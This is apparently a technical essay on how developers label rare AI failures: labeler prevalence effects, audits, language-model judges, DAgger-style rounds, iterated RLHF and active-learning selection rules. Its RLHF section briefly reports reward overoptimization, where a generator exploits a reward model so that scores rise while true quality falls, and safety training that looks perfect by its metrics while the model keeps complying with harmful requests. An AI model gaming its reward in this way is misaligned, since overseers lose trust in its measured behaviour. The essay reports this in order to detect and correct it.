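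They also trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. The classifiers largely inherited the labelers' errors. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves. Within that condition, the classifiers trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts. But every classifier's probabilities were less well calibrated than its training labels.

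The experiment is good evidence that the choice of feedback items affects the finished classifier. It's weaker evidence about failures at 0.1%, which are 200 times rarer than the blasts were. It covered only one task and two levels of feedback, and the researchers reached the 20% rate by showing each harmless cell in four orientations. Recalibration would also be harder for a very rare failure. A feedback set at the true rate would contain almost no bad outputs, and a correction learned from a balanced set would greatly overstate the chance that a random output is bad.

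### Keeping feedback separate from measurement

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items. The measurement set contains bad outputs at their production rate, while the feedback set contains more of them to keep labelers alert. Only the measurement set can be used to estimate the base rate. If a third of the items give feedback and half of those are bad, labelers looking for a failure that occurs in 0.1% of outputs will see bad outputs about 17% of the time, but a third of their work will produce no new labels.

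Other experiments support adding known positives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a target. Participants found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

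In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for two kinds of target and found that the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added targets were of that kind. A feedback set made up of the most obvious failures may therefore do little to help labelers catch subtle ones. Feedback sets should include every known form of the failure, especially those labelers seldom see.

### Relabeling the positives

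When a failure is rare, so few outputs are labeled bad that a developer should have a second person check them all. In the opening example, this takes 119 extra labels, or 0.6% of the budget. If the second labeler has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the two will agree on the bad label for about 18 bad outputs and at most one harmless one. A third person can settle the roughly 100 disagreements, which recovers most of the bad outputs the second labeler missed.

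Labelers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts reviewed false positives at Pinterest, they usually found material close to the policy line. If the second labeler repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 harmless outputs remain alongside the 18 bad ones, and only 27% of the confirmed labels are right. More votes from people with the same misunderstanding won't fix this, so the developer needs clearer instructions or reviewers with more expertise.

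In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), two researchers independently checked 500 comments that Google's raters had already labeled, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The researchers could also mark a comment as impossible to judge without its context. The sample contained 100 comments from each of four types of violation and 100 that the raters had labeled harmless. Up to 2% of the comments labeled as violations appeared to be mistakes, compared with 8% of those labeled harmless, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden.

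### Auditing for misses

Auditing equal numbers of outputs labeled harmful and harmless works well for finding false alarms, but it's much less likely to find misses when failures are rare. Suppose labelers miss six of the 20 bad outputs in a sample of 20,000. Those six are among about 19,900 outputs labeled harmless, so an auditor who checks 100 of that group at random has only a 3% chance of finding any of them.

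Auditing the whole sample at random fails for the same reason, as Markov and colleagues found at OpenAI. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so a random audit of 20 prompts would include a self-harm case less than 1% of the time.

The targeted audit they used instead covered 20 items per content category. Ten came at random from the items annotators had labeled undesired, which reveals false alarms. The other ten came from items that the current classifier rated more than 50% likely to be undesired, which reveals some of the misses. The auditors' answers served as the ground truth for computing the annotators' F1.

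Suppose the auditor confirms eight of the ten items that annotators had labeled undesired. Among the ten high-scoring items, the auditor finds six that are bad, of which the annotators had caught three, and the annotators made no false alarms. That makes 11 correct positives, two false alarms and three misses, for an F1 of

2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 2 + 3) = 0.81

Separate scores for each category showed the team which categories to retrain annotators on. The score is noisy because it is based on only 20 items, and it doesn't estimate overall label accuracy because the sample is so unlike real traffic. The audit also can't find bad outputs that both the annotators and the classifier miss.

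Markov and colleagues used another check to find errors in the training data. They periodically split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged every item where the model's prediction differed from the label and audited a random portion. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they had all the flagged items relabeled. This limits relabeling to suspicious items but can still find both missed positives and false positives.

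### When the labeler is a language model

Using a language model as the labeler doesn't change the arithmetic, so Dobi and colleagues write their prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They compared several models with a single trained human reviewer, using expert labels as the truth. These are the differences in percentage points for one of their two policy areas:

| Labeler | Recall | False positive rate |
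|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three language model reviews | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The models were competitive with the human reviewer, but that is a low standard for labeling rare failures. A false positive rate can't be negative, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. Those items may have been harder to label than ordinary traffic, but if the reviewer made errors at that rate on traffic where 0.1% of outputs were bad, fewer than 4% of the reviewer's positive labels would be right.

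The prevalence effect should disappear if the model judges each output in a separate prompt, because it has no record of how many earlier outputs were harmless. The effect could return if the developer puts many outputs into one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge social-media comments and student answers in groups of 25. Randomly regrouping the same items changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. For four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6% to 15%.

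Some models also flagged fewer comments when they judged them in groups. Gemma-4 labeled 49% of the comments harmful one at a time and 31% in groups. Editing a model's verdicts on earlier items changed its later ones, so a long run of "harmless" verdicts could plausibly influence the next. But Xie and Alanwar didn't vary the share of harmful comments, so they didn't directly test for a prevalence effect.

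Conventional accuracy checks could easily miss the problem, because the models' ability to rank items changed little. Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of each group still left more than half of the changes between groupings. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings from grouping.

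Separate prompts don't guarantee good recall either. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social-media posts, language models missed an average of about 37 of the 46 posts that people had labeled hateful. The models tended to fall back on default labels such as "no" or "neutral". A team that checked only the posts that the models labeled hateful would not have noticed the ones they missed. The sample is small, and the result may not carry over to other languages.

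The instructions given to a labeler also affect its accuracy. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' outputs, with and without telling them which kind of intention to look for. When they weren't told, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the bad outputs instead of 22%, and Claude Opus 4's false positive rate rose from 15% to 66%. Newer models may do better, but asking about one named failure at a time is an easy precaution.

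## Labeling the model's own outputs in rounds when failures are frequent

When a model fails often, its own outputs are usually the best source of training examples. A random sample of them contains the model's failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If four fifths of its failures are invented citations, about four fifths of the failures in the sample will be too. Examples that come from another model, or that people make up, might include mistakes this model never makes and leave out its most common ones.

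Retraining changes which failures occur and how often, so someone has to sample and label the model's outputs again. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, explains why a single batch of good examples may not be enough and offers a procedure for collecting more.

### How small errors compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) taught a program to steer a kart in a video game. A human expert drove laps of a track that floats in space, and the program learned to predict the expert's steering from the image on the screen. Recording more laps didn't make the program fall off less often. The expert's laps were all very similar, so they included few examples of recovering after a drift toward the edge.

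Let ε be the share of steps on which the learner picks the wrong action while it is still on the expert's path, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make about Tε of them. But a learner that has left the expert's path may go wrong on every remaining step. The chance that it has left by step t is at most about tε, so the expected number of mistakes over the whole task is at most about T²ε/2. Ross and Bagnell earlier proved that the extra cost is at most T²ε and that on some tasks it grows with the square of T.

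For a small example, suppose a learner has to write the same digit, 0 or 1, over and over by copying its own last output, and it miscopies 1% of the time. Once it has written the wrong digit, it keeps writing the wrong digit until a second slip happens to reverse the first. Ross and colleagues give a formula that fits this case:

expected mistakes = T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

| Steps (T) | Expected mistakes if errors don't carry over | Expected mistakes if they do |
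|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |

Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of mistakes by 3.6. The growth slows in longer tasks because the learner ends up wrong about half the time, which is the worst it can do here.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

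1. The expert performs the task. The developer records each state and the expert's action in it, and trains a learner on the records.
2. The learner performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole set.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps whichever learner did best on validation data.

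In the kart game, each round consisted of one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. After five rounds the program almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Labeling in rounds also helped in a Super Mario game. A program trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Programs trained in rounds got stuck too, but they then received labels showing how to get free.

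With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This bound grows in proportion to T if u stays constant. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u can grow with T and the bound may be no better than before.

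The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a training method whose average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best single learner in hindsight. The ε in the new bound differs from the ε in the old one because it measures errors on the states that the learners reach. These states may be harder than the expert's, and ε can be low only if some learner of the chosen type can handle them. In the copying example, no amount of expert advice would help a learner that sees only its own last digit. If it could also see the original digit, and learned to choose correctly 99% of the time on its own states, it would make about one mistake in 100 steps instead of 28.7.

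Later theory narrowed the case for DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that learning from recordings doesn't have to produce T² growth. With the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, growth is only linear if the learner can represent a deterministic expert exactly. Without further assumptions, asking the expert questions during training can't improve on that. Foster and colleagues still think interaction probably helps in practice, because of factors their assumptions leave out.

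One such reason is that the learner may be too small to copy the expert exactly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner with access to the expert can then learn something simpler than the expert's whole behavior, namely how good each action is. In the paper's experiments, a method based on this idea beat both DAgger and learning from recordings, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Labels on the model's own outputs will therefore probably help most when the model is weaker than whoever supplies the corrections.

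### From karts to language models

A language model's state is the text so far, including what it has already written. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes in that text cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. They edited the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to train on a language model's own outputs, but a weaker one for models that reason first.

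Two studies tested versions of DAgger on coding agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 30 billion parameters to teach students with 4 and 8 billion. At each turn of a training task, either the teacher or the student acted, chosen at random, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher supplied the right action for every turn. The table shows the share of real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that each student solved.

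| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's own successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger-style rounds | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved about 20 more of the 466 problems with DAgger than with plain imitation. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had created. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this rise if the student had learned the teacher's path but not how to return to it.

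On-policy samples were less useful early in training, when the student failed at nearly everything. After about 3,000 training samples, a student trained only on situations from its own runs solved 13% of a smaller set of 100 problems, while the student that shared control with its teacher solved 20%. The two methods also used different training objectives, which may explain part of the gap. But a weak agent's runs probably contain too many dead ends for it to learn much from them, so this approach can work poorly when failures are very frequent as well as when they are rare.

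In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the student start each task and a stronger model take over after a random number of turns. They kept only the runs that ended in a working fix, and trained the student only on the stronger model's part. This gave a relative improvement over plain imitation of 14% for a 7B model and 13% for a 32B model. Training on the student's own runs, even successful ones, could make the student much worse, partly because it sometimes read the same files over and over and training reinforced this repetition.

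A developer training a generator should use the generator's own samples to find situations to train on, but get the answers for those situations from a more capable source. A filter doesn't need those answers, because it learns to recognize bad outputs rather than to write outputs.

The labels also have to be correct. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that DAgger treats its expert as always right and requires a correction at every step. A teacher model can be wrong, and many of an agent's actions can be judged only much later. In those cases it may be better to label the whole run once its outcome is known.

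### What repeated feedback rounds fix

Chatbot developers use a similar loop, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the current generator's outputs, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the generator learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developer then samples new pairs from the updated generator and repeats the process. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), the developers of Claude and Llama have used this approach.

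A reward model has the same weakness as a filter, because it learned from the old generator's outputs but has to score the new generator's. Overoptimization occurs when the generator finds outputs that the reward model overrates, so scores keep rising while true quality falls. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes iterated RLHF as the usual defense, but an expensive one, since each round needs new labels and another training run. The paper also shows that iterated RLHF can miss errors that are rare in the current model's outputs, which a later section discusses.

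Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the defense over four rounds. Their generator had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model replaced human labelers. After one round, training the generator too far from its starting point made its true score fall below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the generator moved just as far. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

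Of the ways they compared to start each round, the most reliable was to go back to the original generator and train it against the new reward model. Continuing from the latest generator carried its flaws forward, and once a generator had badly overoptimized, later rounds often failed to repair it. Real rounds could go worse, because human labelers tire and change their minds and the simulated labeler did not. Larger reward models made some of the weaker methods more competitive, so the ranking may not hold for much larger systems.

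Other experiments also found that early rounds help most. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of preference training on a model that translates another model's internal states into text. The first few rounds brought large gains and later rounds brought smaller ones, while the outputs became more repetitive. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained negotiating models over four rounds, and their performance could level off or decline slightly once they reached agreement in nearly every negotiation. Both teams kept the model from the round with the best results instead of the last one, as DAgger does.

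### How success uses up the failures

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 random outputs per round and each round of training cuts the failure rate to a fifth.

| Round | Failure rate | Failures found | Labels per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 20 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 20 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4 | 2,500 |

The first round finds 500 of the 624 failures with a quarter of the labels. Later rounds need more labels to find each failure, and the training that follows them prevents fewer failures. Training after the first round prevents 40,000 failures per million outputs, compared with only 1,600 after the third. In a fifth round, with a failure rate of 0.008%, the developer would have a 45% chance of finding no failures. They would then have nothing new to train on and couldn't tell whether the previous round had worked.

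If the developer retrains only the filter, the generator still fails 5% of the time, so every round yields about 500 failures. But the filter catches more of them each round, so the failures it misses, which are the most useful for training it, become rarer in much the same way.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that the share of harmful responses on its evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds. The first round relied mainly on public collections of prompts about harmful topics. The model soon answered most of these safely, so from the second round onward researchers attacked the model themselves to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. The new cases also seem to have been harder to judge, since the accuracy of the classifier for harmful responses fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second. Ordinary traffic would have run out of failures sooner,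 because its failure rate starts much lower than 53%.

Labeling in rounds lets the developer see which failures training has fixed and which new ones it has introduced, and stop collecting examples of problems that no longer exist. Splitting the labels into rounds doesn't by itself find more examples of a rare kind of failure.

### When to stop

After each round, the developer can calculate the average number of labels it took to find a failure, and to find a kind of failure not seen in any earlier round. It makes sense to stop labeling random outputs for training when new kinds of failure have almost stopped appearing and another method would find failures with fewer labels.

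The number of labels that selective labeling needs to find one failure varies. In Markov and colleagues' data, it found one self-harm example per 54 labels. If a developer could match that rate, random labeling would need fewer labels per failure in the first round of the example (20) but more in the second (100). By then the developer would also have about 600 failures for training the classifier that selects what to label.

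The number of new kinds of failure matters because a classifier trained on known failures tends to select outputs that resemble them. Suppose random labeling in round three finds 20 failures. If all 20 are of familiar kinds, the developer has used 500 labels per failure to find near-copies of examples already in the training set, and should stop labeling at random. If the 20 include six new kinds, or about one per 1,700 labels, it's worth continuing to label some random outputs, because selective labeling might never have found those six.

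People can disagree about what counts as a new kind of failure, and someone who sorts finely enough can make every failure look new. A more objective test is to run each failure through a filter trained on the earlier rounds and count it as new if the filter misses it.

*SynAct* (2026) provides indirect support for counting the kinds of failure. It ran ten rounds of feedback on AI agents, rewriting their instructions each time instead of retraining them. In half of the settings, the first round achieved at least 70% of the best improvement seen in any round. In others, progress continued for much longer, and one agent that gained 11.4 percentage points in the first round had gained 20.6 by the sixth. By the researchers' account, one new instruction can repair a single dominant failure, while several kinds of failure take several passes.

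If failures stay common but no new kinds appear, the developer already has plenty of examples, and the problem probably lies in the training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), an account of safety training for a small Portuguese-language model, reports that two rounds of preference training on the model's own outputs failed to stop it from complying with harmful requests. It warns that this kind of training can look perfect by its own metrics while leaving the model's behavior unchanged. Sampling fresh outputs after each round is a good way to detect this problem, and buying another 10,000 labels would be a poor response to it.

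Even after random labeling stops being worthwhile for training, the developer still needs some random labels to measure the failure rate.

### Keeping old failures in the training set

Labels from earlier rounds remain useful, even though the latest batch best represents the current model. By round four, the latest batch contains four failures and 9,996 harmless outputs, so a filter trained from scratch on it alone would have only four positives to learn from. The 500 failures from round one are missing from that batch because training fixed most of them, and a model that never sees them again may relapse. If the developer restarts from the original generator each time, as Wolf and colleagues' results support, the old failures will return unless the training data still covers them.

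DAgger avoids this by training on the data from all rounds, and its proof depends on choosing a learner that does well on all of them together. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds led to better generators than reward models trained on the latest round alone. When they mixed old and new comparisons but kept the total number fixed, the advantage over using only the latest data was slight, so most of the benefit they saw came from having more data rather than from including old data. They didn't study failures that disappear from later samples, where old examples should matter more.

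*Safe RLHF* kept in its training mix prompts that the model already handled safely, alongside those it still failed on. *STAR-S* (2026) describes three rounds of safety training, and the pool for the third round still included 1,000 general-purpose examples from the first, so old data can also help protect abilities unrelated to the failure.

Li and colleagues collected a fresh batch in each round and got good results. But their agents worked on the same sort of software problem throughout, and the teacher labeled every turn, so the new data kept covering what earlier rounds had taught. A failure that has dropped from 5% to 0.04% won't appear often enough in new data to replace the old labels. Those labels remain valid, since an invented citation is still invented whichever version of the model wrote it, and keeping them adds only a little training time.

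## Choosing which outputs to label when failures are infrequent

At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer who labels at random pays for about 1,000 labels per failure. Active learning lowers that cost. It works as a loop:

1. The developer trains a classifier on whatever labels already exist.
2. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabeled outputs.
3. A selection rule picks a small batch from the pool, and people label it.
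4. The developer adds the new labels to the old ones, retrains the classifier, and repeats the loop until the labeling budget runs out.

Most research on active learning concerns the selection rule. The common rules are simple, and each has a weakness when failures are rare.

| Rule | Outputs that people label | Weakness when failures are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Those the classifier rates most likely to be bad | Many resemble failures already labeled |
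| Uncertainty sampling | Those with scores closest to 0.5 | Most can turn out to be harmless |
| Diversity sampling | Those unlike each other or unlike anything labeled so far | Most of the pool is harmless, so most of these are too |
| Random share | Any, with equal probability | Very few are bad |

### OpenAI's moderation experiment

The system that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022 combined three of these rules. Each batch included a random selection of production traffic, a random selection of samples that scored above a threshold in some category of undesired content, and the samples with scores closest to 0.5. Choosing at random from everything above the threshold, instead of taking the highest-scoring samples, keeps the most obvious cases from filling the batch.

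The team then used metadata to adjust the mix of samples, weighting each group by the square root of its size. If the groups were customers, for example, a customer with 10,000 samples would count ten times as much as one with 100, instead of 100 times. They didn't try diversity sampling because they had limited computation.

To test the strategy, they started with 6,000 labeled examples from public data sets and ran three rounds, each of which added about 2,000 labels from a pool of 500,000 scored samples. They ran the whole procedure once with their selection strategy and once with random selection. This is what the shares they report amount to per 2,000 labels:

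| Category | Positives with random selection | Positives with active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 | 17× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 5 | 48 | 10× |
| Hate | 3 | 62 | 18× |
| Threatening hate | 0.6 | 13 | 22× |
| Violence | 10 | 198 | 21× |
| Graphic violence | 5 | 85 | 17× |
| Harassment | 11 | 128 | 12× |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 | 21× |

About 40% of the selected samples belonged to at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifiers trained on the selected samples also improved more in every category. The evidence is weaker for the rarest categories because the validation set had only about 5,500 samples of production traffic. If those samples were chosen at random, about five of them involved self-harm.

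At a rate of 0.09%, the pool of 500,000 samples held about 450 cases of self-harm, and the team's batch of 2,000 labels included 37 of them, or 8%. The constraint was the labeling budget, which had to cover eight categories at once.

At the same hit rate of 1.85%, the developer in our running example would get 370 positives from 20,000 labels instead of 20. But the pool contains only 1,000 failures, so the selection would have to capture 37% of them. The developer would also label one in 50 of the scored outputs, whereas OpenAI labeled one in 250. The hit rate would probably fall as the easy cases ran out.

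Markov and colleagues report results only for the mixture, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the high-scoring outputs or the uncertain ones produced most of the gain. Other research suggests that uncertainty is less reliable than high scores for finding rare failures.

### Why the most uncertain outputs are mostly harmless

Uncertainty sampling is the most common form of active learning, and it makes sense when the classes are about the same size. An output that scores 0.5 is then about equally likely to be bad or harmless, and the developer learns a lot from its label about where the boundary between the two lies.

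When failures are rare, a score of 0.5 often means something else. Developers usually start with about equal numbers of bad and harmless examples, or weight the few bad ones so that they count as much as the harmless ones. A classifier trained this way gives a score of 0.5 to an output that is equally typical of both classes. In a pool where 0.1% of outputs are bad, such an output has only about a 0.1% chance of being bad. In terms of odds,

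odds that the output is bad = score / (1 − score) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the base rate in the pool.

| Score | Chance that the output is bad when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

Labeling the outputs that score near 0.5 would therefore find failures no faster than labeling at random. The outputs with a 50% chance of being failures score near 0.999. Real classifiers don't follow this formula exactly, but the outputs near their decision boundary are still almost all harmless.

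Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *GALAXY*, prove that in the worst case every output in a batch chosen by uncertainty is harmless. Their method, also called GALAXY, searches for the real boundary instead of assuming that it lies at 0.5:

1. Sort the pool by score, and find a labeled bad output and a labeled harmless output that have no other labels between them.
2. Label the output halfway between them in the ranking.
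3. If it is harmless, the boundary lies between it and the bad output. If it is bad, the boundary lies between it and the harmless one. Repeat with the smaller range.
4. When the range has shrunk to two neighbors with different labels, spend the remaining labels on outputs just above and just below that point.

Each label halves the range that could contain the boundary, so finding it among a million outputs takes about 20 labels. If the classifier ranks every bad output above every harmless one, about half of the labels after that go to bad outputs, as long as enough unlabeled bad outputs remain. With an imperfect ranking, bad and harmless outputs sit next to each other in several places, and the method searches around each.

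The researchers tested GALAXY on eight image-classification tasks, in which the rare classes made up between 1% and about a quarter of the images. On a task with house-number photographs, it reached 92% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) after 1,700 labels, while the next best method needed 2,500. On a task with two rare classes of about 1% each, GALAXY needed 1,600 labels and the next best method needed 2,200.

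Later tests were less favorable to GALAXY. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain uncertainty sampling on imbalanced text and image datasets, after labeling 10% and 20% of each pool. Uncertainty sampling scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons on balanced accuracy over the pool, the measure used in the original GALAXY paper, and in 14 of 20 on unseen data. The team had a competing method of its own, but it used both of these methods only as baselines, so it had little reason to favor either.

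GALAXY also prevents several people from labeling a batch at the same time, because each choice of output depends on the previous label. A cruder version avoids this problem. The developer groups the last batch by score, finds the range where about half of the outputs were bad, and takes much of the next batch from that range.

### Why the highest scores aren't enough

If the failures are near the top of the ranking, a developer might label the highest-ranked outputs. This often finds the most failures per label, but many of them do little to improve the classifier because it already recognizes them. In the GALAXY experiments, labeling the most likely positives collected more positives than GALAXY but trained a worse classifier. A similar rule in the comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues did worse than random labeling in 14 of 20 tests on unseen data.

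Those tests measured accuracy averaged over all classes, while someone building a filter may care more about catching failures. Redundancy still matters to them, because a filter that learns only the most obvious failures will miss the others.

*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) proposes a compromise for people searching large image collections for a rare category, such as one plant species. Its rule first takes items that score just above 0.5, then items with higher scores, and takes items below 0.5 only if the batch still has room. Given scores of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, it would select them in the order 0.55, 0.95, 0.45, 0.10.

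The researchers started each search with one positive image and five negatives, and labeled ten images per round for up to 25 rounds. Some categories made up less than one in 10,000 images. They report that the rule consistently beat strong alternatives, producing better classifiers and finding more of each category's variety. They measured variety by sorting each category's images into 32 clusters and counting the clusters in which the search had found at least one image. Developers could apply the same measure to the failures they have labeled, but they wouldn't know how many clusters they had missed entirely.

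With a classifier trained on balanced data and a base rate of 0.1%, almost all outputs scoring just above 0.5 would be harmless. The developer should therefore start from the score at which about half of the outputs are actually bad, instead of a cutoff of 0.5.

### Spending some labels on unexplored outputs

All of these rules rely on the current classifier, and a classifier can be confidently wrong about a whole kind of failure. Suppose a model invents both citations and quotations, but the labeled failures are all invented citations. The classifier may give invented quotations scores close to zero. The quotations would then be neither uncertain nor high-scoring, so nobody would label them.

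Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets*, show how uncertainty sampling can get stuck in this way, labeling one uncertain region over and over while a separate cluster of positives remains undiscovered. Their method, HAL (hybrid active learning), fills each place in a batch by chance. With probability q it takes the item the classifier is most uncertain about, and otherwise it takes an item from a part of the pool where there are few labels. To find such parts, it gives each unlabeled item x the score

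crowding(x) = sum over labeled items z of exp(−distance(x, z) / δ)

and picks the item with the lowest score, which is the one farthest from the existing labels. The constant δ sets how quickly a label's influence fades with distance. A simpler version explores by picking items at random.

The researchers tested HAL on 100,000 artificial data points in 300 clusters, ten of which were positive. Positives made up 0.5% of the points, and there were no labels at the start. When HAL split its labels evenly between uncertainty sampling and exploration, it needed fewer than 2,000 labels to match the classifier that uncertainty sampling alone produced with 14,000. On images of handwritten digits with 1.5% positives, HAL had a clear advantage up to about 3,000 labels, after which the advantage shrank. It had no advantage when the classes were the same size.

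The sevenfold saving is probably close to a best case, because the artificial positives lay in scattered clusters, the situation HAL is designed for. The team also tried 11 values of q and reported the best, which they acknowledge a developer may not be able to do. Still, even random exploration improved on uncertainty sampling alone, so it seems sensible to label some outputs that the classifier's scores would never select.

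### Letting people search for failures

Attenberg and Provost proposed guided learning, in which people search for examples to label instead of relying on the classifier to select them. In one of their data sets, they removed positives until only one page in 10,000 was positive. With 10,000 labels available, neither random labeling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any positive pages.

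Whether searching is worthwhile depends on its cost. In their simulation on newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling were equally cost-effective when finding one example cost as much as labeling eight. In their commercial work, buying several hundred objectionable web pages cost about twice as much as labeling the same number of pages. By comparison, OpenAI's selection strategy used 54 labels per self-harm example.

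That comparison favors search because the web contains an almost unlimited supply of objectionable pages. A pool of a million outputs contains only 1,000 examples of the 0.1% failure, and the rest become harder to find as searchers use up the obvious ones. Attenberg and Provost therefore tested a strategy that starts with search, tracks how much the classifier improves per dollar, and switches to uncertainty sampling when the improvement falls below a set level. When finding one example by search cost as much as eight labels, this strategy produced a classifier with an AUC in the high 0.90s for much less than either method alone.

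Searching by keyword takes even less work, but people are bad at thinking of keywords. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) cites research showing that two people's keyword lists for the same topic tend to overlap very little. Wankmüller compared keyword lists with active learning on finding tweets about refugees, posts that insult disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. With 1,000 labels, active learning's F1 was 0.19 to 0.48 higher than that of the keyword lists. A keyword list can supply a starting set, but it would make a poor filter.

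*Exemplar Guided Active Learning* automates the search, starting from a single example. A language model converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The method then selects texts to label at random, with probabilities that fall with their distance from the example:

chance of selecting text i ∝ exp(−distance from the example / λ)

A small λ keeps the search close to the example, and a large one makes it nearly uniform. Once the search has found a member of the rare class, the method switches to uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling can't find that first member because, according to the paper, classifiers "cannot be uncertain about classes that they have never observed."

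The method also includes a rule for when to stop searching for a class. The developer first chooses a frequency below which a class can be ignored. Because each text's chance of selection is known, the developer can keep estimating how common the class is, and the search stops when the upper bound on that estimate falls below the chosen frequency.

### When the starting set misses a kind of failure

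Searches, keyword lists and single examples tend to favor some kinds of failure over others. Active learning might correct this bias in later rounds, or it might keep collecting the same kinds of failure it started with. Silcock and Löwe tested this by leaving known groups out of the starting set.

Their main task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of about 31,600 social-media comments. The starting set contained 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 comments that were not religious hate speech. Each strategy then selected 100 comments per round for ten rounds. The researchers measured the share of hate speech against the other seven groups that the final classifier caught, averaged over 25 runs.

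| Strategy | Comments it selects | Recall on the omitted groups | Recall on the group in the starting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | Scores nearest 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | Scores that change most when parts of the network are switched off at random | 9% | 23% |
| BADGE | Uncertain and unlike each other | 10% | 22% |
| CAL | Similar to labeled comments but with different scores | 14% | 20% |
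| Core-Set | Farthest from any labeled comment | 16% | 30% |
| Discriminative active learning (DAL) | Least like the labeled set | 55% | 53% |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | DAL, with half the batch from comments the classifier considers hateful | 37% | 34% |
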